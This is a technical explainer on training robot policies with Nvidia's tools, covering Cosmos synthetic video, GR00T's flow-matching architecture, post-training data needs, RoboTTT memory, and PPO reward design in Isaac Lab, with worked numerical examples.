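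A wrong value in the library can lead a policy to learn behavior that fails on a real robot. Suppose two fingers hold a part of mass *m* from either side, each pressing with force *N*. Friction supports the part if 2*μN* ≥ *mg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. For a half-kilogram metal part with *μ* = 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the library wrongly gives *μ* as 0.8, about 3.1 newtons is enough in the simulator. A policy that learned to press with 3.5 newtons would therefore hold the part in simulation but drop it in reality.

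Shapes and joints are easier to obtain because engineers have usually drawn them already. In NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse* (2026), the start-up Sensori uses a SimReady export tool to move its robot's geometry, joints and configuration data from design software into Nvidia's simulator. The friction between a rubber fingertip and an oily part isn't in a design drawing, so somebody has to measure it or train the robot across a range of values. A library of 2,000 items won't contain most customers' own parts, so it saves more work on the surrounding shelves, conveyors and robots than on the parts themselves.

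### How the Astra workflow produces video

A world model can produce examples without anyone building a scene. In Nvidia's Berlin workflow for synthetic data, ChatGPT Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released on 3 September, helps to post-train the Cosmos model that generates the video. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with very good results after five attempts. Astra doesn't move a robot in the Nvidia workflow, where it presumably does the work of an engineer, preparing files, starting training runs and checking the results.

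News reports of the Berlin release do not list the individual steps. The clearest guide to them is a recipe that Nvidia published in March for an older Cosmos model, Apte, Jin and Nanda, in *Leveraging World Foundation Models for Synthetic Trajectory Generation in Robot Learning*. It has a person type the commands that an agent such as Astra could run. With the recovery of movements added, the process is:

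1. Collect videos of the robot at work, each with a written instruction. The recipe uses clips of a humanoid called GR1, for example moving a banana from a plate to a table.
2. Post-train Cosmos on these clips, so that it generates this robot's arms and hands and not a generic machine's.
3. Give Cosmos a still image and a new instruction, and generate five clips of 93 frames each.
4. Have a second model, Cosmos Reason 2, score each clip for physical plausibility, and discard the poor ones.
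5. Work out which robot movements would have produced each remaining clip.
6. Train the policy on the clips and movements together.

Two other Nvidia guides show how much of this an agent can take over. In one, Nvidia had a coding agent post-train Cosmos 3, the current generation, to answer questions about traffic video. Accuracy rose from 54.41 per cent to 87.14 per cent, then to 93.35 per cent after an automatic search for better training settings. In the other, NVIDIA (2026) reduces data generation to two prompts, one to check and set up the computers and one to run the job. The company reports assembling datasets up to 60 times faster than with traditional methods. The guide's five ready-made jobs cover driving scenes, image search, changes of weather and lighting, rare events and product defects. None involves a robot handling objects, so these figures support the claim that agents save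 engineers' time but do not show that the resulting data makes a better robot.

### Filtering clips and recovering movements

A generated clip can look convincing even when it shows a part passing through the side of a box. Apte and colleagues therefore use Cosmos Reason 2 to check whether solid objects keep their shape, whether things fall and collide properly, and whether anything changes abruptly between frames. The model scores each clip from 1 to 5. They recommend removing clips that score 1 or 2 and keeping those that score 4 or 5.

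Generating five clips raises the chance of getting a usable one. If each clip independently has probability *p* of being usable, the chance that at least one of five is usable is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. With *p* = 0.3, this is 83 per cent.

The benefit depends on the filter recognising the good clip, and one of the recipe's own examples casts doubt on that. Cosmos Reason 2 gave the lowest score to a clip in which the robot failed to grasp a green pepper, and it also listed as a fault that a person in the scene kept their hand still. Both events are physically possible. Removing failed grasps is sensible if the policy will copy whatever is in its training data, but in this example a score meant to measure physical plausibility reflected whether the robot succeeded. Apte and colleagues warn that the model can miss fine physical detail and that its scores may change with the wording of the prompt.

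The surviving clips still lack commands. Recovering them requires the reverse of what a world model normally does. A forward model takes an image *oₜ* and an action *aₜ* and predicts the next image. An inverse dynamics model takes two images and estimates the action that connects them:

*âₜ* = *g*(*oₜ*, *oₜ₊₁*)

Developers train *g* on real recordings of the robot, which include both images and commands, then apply it to the generated frames. NVIDIA's *R2D2 Boost Robot Training with World Foundation Models* calls the resulting pairs of video and actions "neural trajectories". Cosmos 3 can do this step itself, according to The Context's *Cosmos 3's Real Value* (2026).

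Inverse dynamics works only for actions that visibly change the images, such as bending the elbow by ten degrees. Squeezing a metal part with 5 newtons or with 20 can produce identical images, in which case no function *g* can distinguish the two forces.

### Results on real robots

Despite these weaknesses, generated video has helped a real humanoid learn new behaviours. In *DreamGen* (2025), the research behind Nvidia's method, Jang and colleagues started with recordings of a GR1 humanoid picking things up and putting them down in one environment. They post-trained a video model on these recordings, had it generate clips of other behaviours, recovered the movements from the clips and trained a GR00T model on the result. The robot could then perform 22 new behaviours. Average success on these in the familiar environment rose from 11.2 per cent without the generated data to 43.2 per cent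 with it. In environments where nobody had recorded the robot, it rose from zero to 28.5 per cent.

These are large improvements for tasks that no operator had demonstrated, but the robot still failed more than half the time in the familiar room and about seven times in ten elsewhere, far more often than a factory or a household would accept. At this level, generated video is a good way to give a robot a first attempt at a new task, which the team can then improve with a few real demonstrations. The Context similarly describes the goal as "candidate data that reality can reject quickly".

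Nvidia's GRAIL applies world models to a harder problem, loco-manipulation, in which a humanoid walks and handles objects at the same time. Operators find this difficult to demonstrate because the legs, waist and hands must move together. GRAIL generates three-dimensional objects and complete scenes that can run in a simulator, which calculates contacts and forces that can only be inferred from plain video. Docca lists GRAIL among six finalists for the best paper awards at the November robot learning conference but reports no success rates, so a team deciding whether to use it can't tell from that account how often a physical humanoid completes the tasks.

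### Can video teach a robot to use its hands?

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot, thinks much of this effort is going into the wrong data. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that companies cannot teach robots fine handling by showing them video of people, because human dexterity depends on touch. The skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video records none of their signals. Brooks described an experiment in which a person took about four times as long to light a match once their fingertips were numbed.

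Brooks also thinks the field doesn't yet know what touch data to collect. Speech and image recognition learned from huge datasets, but engineers had already spent decades working out how to capture and prepare sound and pictures, and nobody has done the same for touch.

EgoScale is good evidence against the strongest form of this claim. Its training video contained no touch data, yet it made a robot with many-jointed hands considerably more successful. Hand tracking probably explains part of the difference, because it supplies finger positions that a model would otherwise have to estimate from pixels. The match experiment is also weaker evidence against video than it first appears, because the person with numb fingers did light the match. This suggests that sight and knowledge of the right movements can be enough to succeed slowly, although that person had spent a lifetime learning those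 movements with working fingertips.

Hand tracking records where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed, so the objection still holds for tasks whose outcome depends on force. O'Shei, who is enthusiastic about Human 1M, accepts that human video lacks data on touch and the torque in each joint. Robot hands with touch sensors, such as those on the two reference humanoids, can record some of this data, but only while somebody is running the robot, which is the slow process that human video was supposed to avoid.

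Researchers have begun to build datasets that include touch. *Hoi!* (2026) covers 381 objects with moving parts, of the kind found in homes, in 38 environments. People operated each one with a bare hand, a hand with a wrist camera and two kinds of gripper. The force and touch readings come from the tools, so they can show how hard to pull a stiff door but not how fingertips roll a screw. For *HRDexDB*, Lim, Ha and colleagues (2026) recorded human and robot hands grasping the same 100 objects, with touch signals as well as video. *HRDexDB* is closer to what Brooks wants, though grasping an object is easier than turning it in the hand.

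Both collections are small compared with video collections. *Hoi!* has 3,048 sequences. Even if each lasted a minute, they would total about 51 hours, roughly one two-thousandth of the public part of Human 1M. Touch collections will also be harder to expand, because touch sensors differ in what they measure and where they sit on the hand, so readings from one robot may be of little use to a policy for another. Developers can combine video from Nvidia, Build AI and Reka with modest effort because almost any camera produces a grid of pixels.

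## Adapting a general robot model to a task

Post-training adapts a GR00T model to one robot and one task. How the model turns an image into movement explains much of what post-training can fix.

### A slow part and a fast part

Nvidia described its first open model in *GR00T N1* (2025). The developers named the model's two parts System 2 and System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's slow and fast modes of thought.

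System 2 is a vision-language model, the kind that can answer questions about a picture. It takes the camera image and an instruction such as "put the part in the box" and produces lists of numbers that represent both. It runs ten times a second.

System 1 produces the movements. It is a diffusion transformer, a type of network that image generators also use to turn random noise into pictures. It uses System 2's output and the robot's current joint positions to turn noise into a sequence of 16 actions, called an action chunk. At 120 actions a second, a chunk covers about 0.13 seconds of movement, and a data-centre processor took about 0.064 seconds to compute one. The split between the two systems suits the task because the hand's position changes within a tenth of a second while the box's identity stays the same.

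Robots differ in their number of joints, so GR00T N1 has two small networks for each kind of robot. One converts the robot's joint readings into a common format, and the other converts the model's output back into commands. The large networks in between are the same for every robot, so one model can control both a single arm and a humanoid with many-jointed hands.

### Turning noise into movement

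System 1 learns through a method called flow matching. Let *A* be a chunk of actions from a recording, and let ε be a chunk of the same size filled with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Training mixes the two in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

*X*(τ) = τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. As τ increases, the mixture travels in a straight line from ε to *A*, so its velocity is *A* − ε. The network *V* learns to predict this velocity by making the following loss as small as possible:

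*L*(θ) = E ‖*V*(φ, *X*(τ), *q*, τ; θ) − (*A* − ε)‖²

Here θ is the network's adjustable weights, φ is the output of the vision-language part, and *q* is the robot's current joint state. The squared double bars denote the sum of squared errors, and E is the average over recordings, noise samples and values of τ.

When the robot runs, there is no recorded *A*. The model starts from noise and follows its own predicted velocity in *K* equal steps:

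*X*(τ + 1/*K*) = *X*(τ) + *V*/*K*

GR00T N1 turns noise into a joint command in four steps. If the noise value for one joint is 1.0 and the correct position is 0.2, the velocity is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Each step adds a quarter of that, or −0.2, so the value goes from 1.0 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and finally 0.2.

*GR00T N1* prints the loss with the opposite sign, using ε − *A* as the target. This must be a misprint, because the paper's step formula adds the velocity. In the example, the printed target would give a velocity of +0.8 and move the command from 1.0 to 1.8. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026), a later Nvidia project built on GR00T 1.7, prints *A* − ε. The misprint matters only to someone writing the training code from the paper.

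Predicting the action directly is simpler but fails when there are two good ways to do something. Suppose a post stands between the hand and the box, and operators went round it on the left (−1) half the time and on the right (+1) the other half. A network that minimises the squared error of a single prediction learns the average, 0, which sends the hand into the post. With flow matching, the random starting value determines which side the hand takes. If a perfectly trained network starts at 0.5, the four steps lead to 0.38, 0.31, 0.42 and 1.00, so the hand goes right. Starting at −0.5 gives the same values with the opposite sign, so the hand goes left. The path is no longer straight because at first the noise could belong to either recorded movement.

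### What changed in GR00T 1.7

GR00T 1.7, the version in the Berlin workflows, keeps the two-part design but has 3 billion parameters, up from 2.2 billion in GR00T N1. Its vision-language part is Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which replaced the Eagle model of version 1.6, according to NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), the model card for a version trained to pick up apples. GR00T N1 shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Cosmos-Reason2-2B accepts images at different resolutions and in their original proportions, so it can use sharper images, which make a small connector easier to find.

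Nvidia also added the 20,000 hours of first-person video from EgoScale to the training data. However, according to its documentation on Hugging Face, the model performs comparably to version 1.6, though it generalises better and follows instructions more closely. A team with a working policy on 1.6 therefore has little reason to start again, unless its robot keeps failing on new objects or picking up the wrong one. The licence is Apache 2.0, so companies can use the model in products.

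### World action models and GR00T 2

GR00T 2 is a world action model: it predicts how the scene will change as well as which actions to take. GR00T 1.7 is a vision-language-action model, which predicts only the actions. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) sets the two designs side by side. In simplified notation, the difference is in what each model outputs:

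- Vision-language-action model: *P*(*A* | *o*, *g*)
- World action model: *P*(*O*′, *A* | *h*, *g*)

Here *o* is the current observation, *g* the instruction, *h* the recent observations and *O*′ a short sequence of future camera frames. When a robot pushes a plug into a socket, for example, a world action model predicts both the arm's movement and images of the plug going in.

GR00T 2 grew out of DreamZero, a research model described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). DreamZero applies flow matching to video and actions together. One diffusion transformer receives past frames, the instruction and the joint state, and removes the noise from both the future frames and the actions. After the robot moves, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory. Without this correction, a small error in one predicted frame would carry over into the next.

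The main benefit of predicting frames is that a model can train directly on human video, because the video contains the next frame to check each prediction against. Human video contains no robot commands, so GR00T N1 needed substitutes, short codes that summarised the change between two frames. Nvidia had taken a step towards frame prediction with GR00T N1.5, which learned to match a compressed description of the future scene without generating images.

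There is some evidence that the approach works. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that GR00T 2's pretraining included about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, roughly four times as much as Nvidia has made public. In a controlled experiment, adding more human video raised the model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50 to 70 per cent. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports a separate comparison using the same recipe, data and computing power, in which starting from the Cosmos 3 world model raised success on the simulated RoboLab tasks from 28.1 to 36.8 per cent. The gain is useful, but the resulting policy still failed on most attempts.

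NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* explains that world action models are prone to depth errors because most of their training video comes from single cameras, which give poor information about depth. A robot can stop short of an object or push past it even when the predicted images look right. The guide also lists transfer between very different robot bodies as an open problem.

GR00T 2 is a less certain basis for a project than 1.7. *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that Nvidia planned to release the model's weights, code and adaptation recipes in December, but had not stated a licence by mid-November. For a company that needs commercial rights now, 1.7 is the better choice.

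### Post-training step by step

Post-training by imitation uses the same flow-matching loss as the original training, but on the team's own recordings. The procedure is:

1. Record demonstrations on the robot, each with camera video, joint states, commands and a written instruction, and convert them to the dataset format GR00T reads.
2. Match the robot's joints and cameras to the model's inputs and outputs.
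3. Choose which weights to train and which to freeze.
4. Train.
5. Test the policy on the robot, with the objects in positions that were not in the recordings.

Errors in matching the joints cause some of the most confusing failures. robocurve's *GR00T N1.7*, a version for a pair of YAM arms, uses 14 numbers for each action. The first six control the left arm and the seventh controls its gripper, and the other seven control the right arm and gripper in the same order. A chunk of 16 actions is therefore 224 numbers. On the Agile ONE SN, it would be 1,136 if the policy controlled all 71 joints.

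Some errors are obvious. According to one model card on Hugging Face, the program crashes at the first step if the model produces chunks of 40 actions and the surrounding software expects 50. Fixing this requires no retraining.

Confusing absolute and relative commands is more dangerous because the software doesn't crash. robocurve's model outputs absolute joint positions. A model for the Unitree G1 humanoid, *GR00T N1.7 — Unitree G1 BrainCo Pick* on Hugging Face, outputs relative targets for the arms and absolute commands for the hands. If a joint is at 1.0 and should go to 0.2, the relative command is −0.8. Software that treats this as an absolute position will move the joint to −0.8, well past the target. A team should replay a recorded demonstration through the whole system at low speed before letting the policy control the robot.

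Which weights to train depends on how unfamiliar the robot and its surroundings are. Nvidia kept the language component of GR00T N1 frozen and trained the rest. Freezing it saves memory and makes the model less likely to lose its general understanding of instructions while it learns one task. Training the image encoder can help when the camera images look very different from the original training images, but it takes more memory. On one A6000, a workstation graphics card, Nvidia could process up to 200 examples at a time with the encoder frozen, but only up to 16 when training it.

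Nvidia recommends a graphics card with at least 16 GB of memory to run version 1.7 and 40 GB or more to post-train it, according to CodeForGeek's *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1.7 and Newton 1.4 Explained*. Many laboratories already own such a card or can rent one. In *GR00T-N1.7 finetuned on super_chatton*, the Hugging Face user nvkartik trained the model on 100 demonstrations on a cheap SO-101 arm, which took 5 hours and 49 minutes on one H100, a data-centre processor. The loss fell from 1.06 to 0.016, so the model learned to reproduce the recorded movements closely, but a policy can do that and still miss the object when somebody moves it.

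### How many demonstrations?

The amount of data varies enormously between projects:

| Model | Robot and job | Recordings for post-training |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1 | GR1 humanoid; packing, pouring, handing over objects | 15 minutes to 3 hours per task |
| GR00T 1.7 | SO-101 arm; one dataset | 100 demonstrations, about 41 minutes in total |
| GR00T 1.7 | Unitree G1 with BrainCo hands; tabletop picking and placing | 1,598 demonstrations |
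| GR00T 1.7 and RoboTTT | Two YAM arms; three assembly tasks | 5 to 8 hours per task |
| GR00T 2 | 50 test tasks | Five demonstrations per task, under 3 minutes in total |

A sensible first attempt with GR00T 1.7 is probably 50 to 100 demonstrations of a short task. Too few demonstrations can make a workable method look like a failure, as an experiment with a different policy shows. Le Fil Robotique's *De 12 à 200 démonstrations* (2026) compares four methods on an SO-101 arm that had to pick up the right object from among distractors. ACT, a policy trained from scratch, succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100.

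A general model should need fewer demonstrations, and GR00T 2 apparently needs very few. Its light post-training takes about 30 minutes on one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. But the five demonstrations took under three minutes in total, an average of less than 36 seconds each, so the tasks were short. The assembly tasks in the table took one to five minutes each, and a team planning work of that length can expect to record for hours.

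The recordings need to be varied as well as numerous. If the box is in the same place in a hundred recordings, the same movement always works, so the model may not learn to use the camera. The operator should move the box and the part between recordings and include some recoveries from near misses.

### How well GR00T 2 performs

According to 虎嗅网, GR00T 2's average success rate across 50 tasks was 40 per cent with no demonstrations, 71 per cent after one and 95 per cent after five. Docca gives a more flattering account of the same test, saying the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once without task demonstrations. If both figures are right, the model succeeded about half the time on those 40 tasks and never on the other ten. Completing a task at least once is a weak test, because a policy that works one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

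The closest comparison is with GEN-1.5, a model from the robotics company Generalist AI. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports average success of 59 per cent on ten simple tasks after one example, and 83 per cent after brief training on about 50 examples. GR00T 2's figures are higher with fewer demonstrations, but the tasks and robots were different. The one-example results also measure different abilities, because GEN-1.5 used its example without changing its weights, while GR00T 2 was trained further on its example. This makes GEN-1.5 more convenient for someone who wants a robot to start a job as soon as it has been shown how.

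GR00T 2 can also learn a task from demonstrations that weren't performed on the robot itself. In a chemistry test, a robot had a 65 per cent success rate at laying filter paper in a funnel and wetting it after the model had seen only human demonstrations of the task. A YAM arm assembled a toy truck with 60 per cent success after demonstrations with a hand-held gripper. The robot still needs some general movement data of its own first, so a laboratory can't train a completely new humanoid on video of people alone.

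General-purpose AI models are a more serious challenge to GR00T than other robot models are. At the November launch, Jim Fan, who leads Nvidia's robotics research, joked that winter was coming for people in the field now that models such as GPT-6 Astra can control robots directly. With software that let it work as an agent, Astra completed 74.8 per cent of the tasks in RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, and beat several specialised robot models. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, compared with 27.6 for its predecessor. Docca writes that GR00T 2 ranks in the top three on both benchmarks, but only among vision-language-action and world action models, so the ranking excludes Astra and Claude.

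Speed is now the main reason to use a specialised model. Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to work out each action, while a part that starts to slip hits the floor in less than a second. Turbo, the small version of GR00T 2, takes about an eighth of a second on a robot's own computer. General models may well get faster, but for now the two kinds work best together. Nvidia tested a set-up in which a reasoning model plans the job and checks progress while GR00T 2 does the grasping and inserting. If a part falls, the planner can use other tools to deal with it before the work resumes. With this set-up, the robot successfully assembled each of three kinds of toy in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 when GR00T 2 worked alone.

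### How post-trained policies fail

New objects are a common cause of failure. The robot may reach for a familiar object nearby, or reach for the right one but close its fingers as if it were gripping the object in the recordings. Reaching for the wrong object suggests that the model has misunderstood the image or the instruction, while a bad grip on the right object calls for more demonstrations of grasping. Before any post-training, GR00T N1 scored 11 out of 15 on a test of putting five unfamiliar objects into an unfamiliar container. It had three attempts at each object and got half a point for a correct grasp that didn't end with the object in the container.

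When changed lighting causes a failure, the robot usually makes the right movement in the wrong place. The arm reaches normally but closes beside the part, perhaps because a shadow or reflection has altered the part's outline in the image. Restoring the old lighting is an easy test. If the policy works again, the team needs recordings under more kinds of light, or copies of the existing recordings with the lighting altered.

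Long tasks fail differently, because errors add up and the robot loses its place. If each of ten independent stages succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time. GR00T 1.7 also acts on the current image alone, so it can't distinguish two stages of an assembly that look alike. Jiang and colleagues saw policies skip stages or make movements from another stage. When a drill missed its screw, policies with little memory went on to the next stage as if the screw were tight.

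### A longer memory with RoboTTT

RoboTTT gives GR00T 1.7 a memory of about 8,000 time steps, or between four and five minutes of movement. Showing the model some earlier images instead doesn't reliably work. When Jiang and colleagues added a single earlier frame to GR00T 1.7, its score on a toy car assembly fell from 57 to 39.5 per cent. They suggest the extra image makes the policy more likely to rely on accidental patterns in the recordings. Storing every past image would also make each decision slower than the last.

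RoboTTT instead stores the past in a small network inside the model, whose weights keep changing while the robot works. The name refers to this "test-time training". At each step *t*, the model computes a key *kₜ*, which works like a label, and some content *cₜ* to store under it. It then adjusts the small network *f*, with weights *W*, so that the key brings back the content:

*Wₜ* = *Wₜ₋₁* − η∇‖*f*(*kₜ*; *Wₜ₋₁*) − *cₜ*‖²

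η sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to *W*, the direction in which the error grows fastest. For example, the network could be *f* = *W* × *k*, with *W* starting at 0, *k* = 1, *c* = 0.5 and η = 0.25. The first update moves *W* to 0.25 and the second to 0.375, so the answer to the same key gets closer to 0.5 each time. The memory has a fixed size, so a decision in the fifth minute takes no longer than one in the first. The rest of the model's weights stay frozen while the robot works.

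The researchers tested RoboTTT on a pair of YAM arms against the standard GR00T 1.7, the version with one extra frame, and GDN, which has a simpler kind of memory. All four had post-training on the same task data. The table gives the number of complete successes:

| Task | RoboTTT | GR00T 1.7 | GR00T 1.7 with one earlier frame | GDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car, about 2 minutes | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
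| Electronic circuit, about 1 minute | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Gear robot, about 5 minutes and ten stages | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The advantage on the toy car and the circuit is large. The gear robot result mainly shows that the task is possible, since two successes in ten attempts are too little data for a good estimate of the true success rate. At 20 per cent, RoboTTT is also a long way from useful assembly work. If the ten stages were equally hard and independent, that rate would mean completing each stage about 85 per cent of the time.

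Pretraining with a longer memory seems to help. With 8,000 steps, RoboTTT's average task completion score, which includes credit for partial work, was 71.5 per cent. With 1,000 steps, about half a minute, it was 43.9 per cent, slightly below GR00T 1.7 with one extra frame. Every task lasted longer than half a minute, so the robot spent much of each attempt beyond the length that the 1,000-step model had trained for.

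Memory also lets the robot learn from a demonstration without post-training on that version of the task. The researchers showed RoboTTT one video of a person assembling a circuit in an arrangement that was new to the model, then told it only to "assemble circuit". It built the right circuit in 6 of 10 attempts, while GDN never did. RoboTTT had already trained on many pairs of human videos and robot recordings of other circuits, so this ability is much narrower than learning any job from one video.

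Another use is learning to recover from mistakes. The team recorded 100 attempts at the toy car in which a person took over whenever the robot went wrong. The usual method trains the policy on the human corrections and discards the robot's errors. RoboTTT keeps the errors in its memory during training but imitates only the corrections, so it learns which correction goes with which error. This improved its score by 36 per cent, while the usual method improved the two models with memory by an average of 13 per cent. After missing a screw, the robot would lift the drill, line it up again and retry.

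RoboTTT takes more computation to train than an ordinary policy, and its pretraining used 16 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Its developers acknowledge that it doesn't handle every failure that occurs in use. They propose combining it with reinforcement learning, so that training rewards success directly.

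## Practising in simulation

A policy trained by imitation copies its operators, so it may not recover from a mistake that none of them made. With reinforcement learning, the policy learns which movements work by trying them and making its own mistakes. Developers on Nvidia's platform do most of this training in simulation, using Isaac Lab, because a humanoid may fall thousands of times before it can walk across a room.

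### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps, often about 50 per second, and uses four quantities:

- The state *sₜ* is the situation at step *t*, including the position and speed of every joint and object. A real robot can sense only part of it, so a policy meant for hardware usually has to work from that part.
- The action *aₜ* is what the policy tells the robot to do next, for example a target position for each joint.
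- The reward *rₜ* is a number that scores the result of that step.
- The return *Gₜ* is the total of present and future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

*Gₜ* = *rₜ* + γ*rₜ₊₁* + γ²*rₜ₊₂* + …

The discount factor γ is often 0.99. At 50 steps per second, a reward two seconds away counts 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) as much as an immediate one. The policy can therefore learn to bend the robot's knees now, despite a small penalty, because that prevents a fall a second later.

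Isaac Lab trains one policy on many simulated copies of the robot at once. The copies start in slightly different positions, and the policy adds some randomness to its actions, so they try different movements. When a copy falls, the program stands it up and starts it again. After a short period, often about half a second of simulated time, a learning rule updates the policy using the experience of all the copies.

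If 4,096 copies run at real-time speed, they gather 4,096 hours of experience, or about 171 days, in one hour. At 50 steps per second, that is 737 million actions. At ten times real-time speed, they would gather almost five years of experience in the same hour.

Keeping all the work on the graphics processor makes this practical. *Isaac Lab* (2025), the paper describing the framework, credits the framework's predecessor, Isaac Gym, with first showing that a single graphics processor could handle the whole process for complex robot tasks. Isaac Gym cut training from days to hours by passing the simulated results straight to the learning software.

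### How PPO updates the policy

The most common learning rule for this work is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2017. It adjusts the policy's weights θ to make the following quantity as large as possible:

*L*(θ) = E[min(ρₜ*Âₜ*, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*Âₜ*)]

ρₜ = π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*; θ) / π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*; θ₀)

The ratio ρₜ compares how likely the action is under the new weights θ with how likely it was under the old weights θ₀. A ratio of 1.5 means the update has made the action 50 per cent more likely.

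*Âₜ* is the advantage, which is how much better or worse the action turned out than expected. A second network, called the critic, predicts the return from each state. If it predicted 10 and the robot got 12, the advantage is +2. The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, or 0.8 and 1.2 with the usual ε of 0.2. E is the average over all the recorded steps.

If the old policy takes a long stride with probability 0.10 and the advantage is +2, raising the probability to 0.12 gives a ratio of 1.2 and a score of 2.4. Raising it to 0.15 would give a score of 3.0 without the limit, but the clipped score stays at 2.4, so going beyond 0.12 brings no further gain in training.

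The minimum matters when an update makes a bad action more likely. If the advantage is −2 and the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the unclipped score is −3.0 and the clipped score is −2.4. PPO uses the lower score, −3.0, so clipping does not weaken the correction that brings the probability back down.

PPO limits the changes because the copies gathered their experience under the old policy, and that experience is a poor guide to a policy that makes the robot move very differently. One overly large update could make every copy fall over, and the next round of training would then consist almost entirely of falls.

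### A reward for walking

The developer has to write the reward, and a small error in it can produce the wrong behaviour. A simple reward for walking is:

*rₜ* = *w*ᵥ*v*Δ*t* − *w*ₑ*P*Δ*t* − *w*f*f*

Here *v* is the forward speed in metres per second, *P* is the motors' power use in watts, Δ*t* is the length of a time step, and *f* is 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise. The three weights *w* set how much each term matters. Summed over a whole attempt, the terms measure the distance covered, the energy used and whether the robot fell.

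The table compares three behaviours over a two-second attempt, without discounting. One column uses sensible weights of 1 per metre, 0.001 per joule and 5 for a fall. The other two columns each change one of these weights.

| Behaviour | Distance | Energy | Falls | Sensible weights | Energy weight raised to 0.01 | Fall weight cut to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 m | 40 J | 0 | −0.04 | **−0.4** | −0.04 |
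| Walk | 1.6 m | 300 J | 0 | **1.3** | −1.4 | 1.3 |
| Lunge forward and fall | 2 m | 300 J | 1 | −3.3 | −6.0 | **1.6** |

If the reward penalises energy use too heavily, the best policy is to stand still. If it penalises falling too lightly, the robot scores higher by throwing itself forward, because it covers more ground in two seconds than it would by walking. In both cases, PPO would be correctly maximising the reward it was given.

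Longer attempts would also discourage lunging. In ten seconds, the walking robot would cover 8 metres and score 6.5, while the one that lunged would still score 1.6. Many developers instead reward the robot for matching a chosen speed, so it gains nothing by going faster.

Early in training, even the sensible weights can keep a robot from learning to walk. A robot that can't walk yet loses about 5 points each time it tries and falls, but only 0.04 by standing still, so it may learn to stand still. Developers can start with a smaller penalty for falling and increase it as the robot improves.

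### What Isaac Lab 3.0 adds

Nvidia put Isaac Lab 3.0 into early access in March 2026. The best date for its general release is 21 October, when Nvidia announced it in Berlin. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) says Nvidia introduced it on 9 November, but that was its second presentation, to a research audience. The release date of version 3.0.0 in the project's GitHub repository would show exactly when the finished code appeared.

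凤凰网 lists training on several graphics processors among the main features of Isaac Lab 3.0. Each processor simulates its own group of robots and works out an update, and the program averages the updates. Two processors simulating 4,096 robots each would gather 341 days of experience in an hour at real-time speed. Isaac Lab could already train on several processors before version 3.0, so this feature isn't much of a reason to upgrade.

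The choice of physics engine is more important. Version 3.0 can run the same robot and task on either PhysX or Newton. Docca adds that users can choose how to produce camera images, have AI agents set up training environments and use a new library to train models such as GR00T by reinforcement learning.

### Choosing between Newton and PhysX

A physics engine calculates how everything in a simulation moves from one instant to the next. PhysX is Nvidia's long-established engine and the traditional default in Isaac Lab. Nvidia checked Isaac Lab's robots, sensors and tasks on PhysX first and measures the other engines against it, according to NVIDIA's *PhysX Backend*.

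Newton is a newer open-source engine founded by Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Disney Research. It offers several solvers, each suited to different objects. The main one is MuJoCo Warp, a version of DeepMind's MuJoCo simulator that runs on graphics processors. Disney's Kamino handles mechanisms whose parts form closed loops, such as legs with parallel linkages, and VBD handles cables, cloth and rubber.

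The engines differ most in how they model contact. MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft, so surfaces can sink into each other a little, and a held object can slowly slip even when friction should stop it. Developers can reduce the slip by changing the solver's settings. PhysX uses a different approximation with its own settings, so a policy trained in one engine may grip too loosely in the other.

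The collision shape matters when simulating gears, for example, because two gears can't mesh if a simplified outline fills the gaps between their teeth. Newton can instead use a signed distance field, which stores how far each nearby point is from the real surface. PhysX can use distance fields too, so a team working with gears doesn't have to switch engines just for this.

Newton can also spread contact over an area, which lets fingers resist twisting. Suppose two fingertips pinch a 100-gram rod, each pressing with *N* = 5 newtons over a circular patch of radius *R* = 5 mm, and the coefficient of friction *μ* is 0.5. Each patch can resist a torque of about ⅔*μNR*, or 0.0083 newton-metres. Together, the fingers can stop the rod from swinging if they hold it within about 17 mm of its centre of mass. If each finger touched the rod at a single point, the fingers could not resist twisting, and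 the rod would swing whenever the robot held it off-centre.

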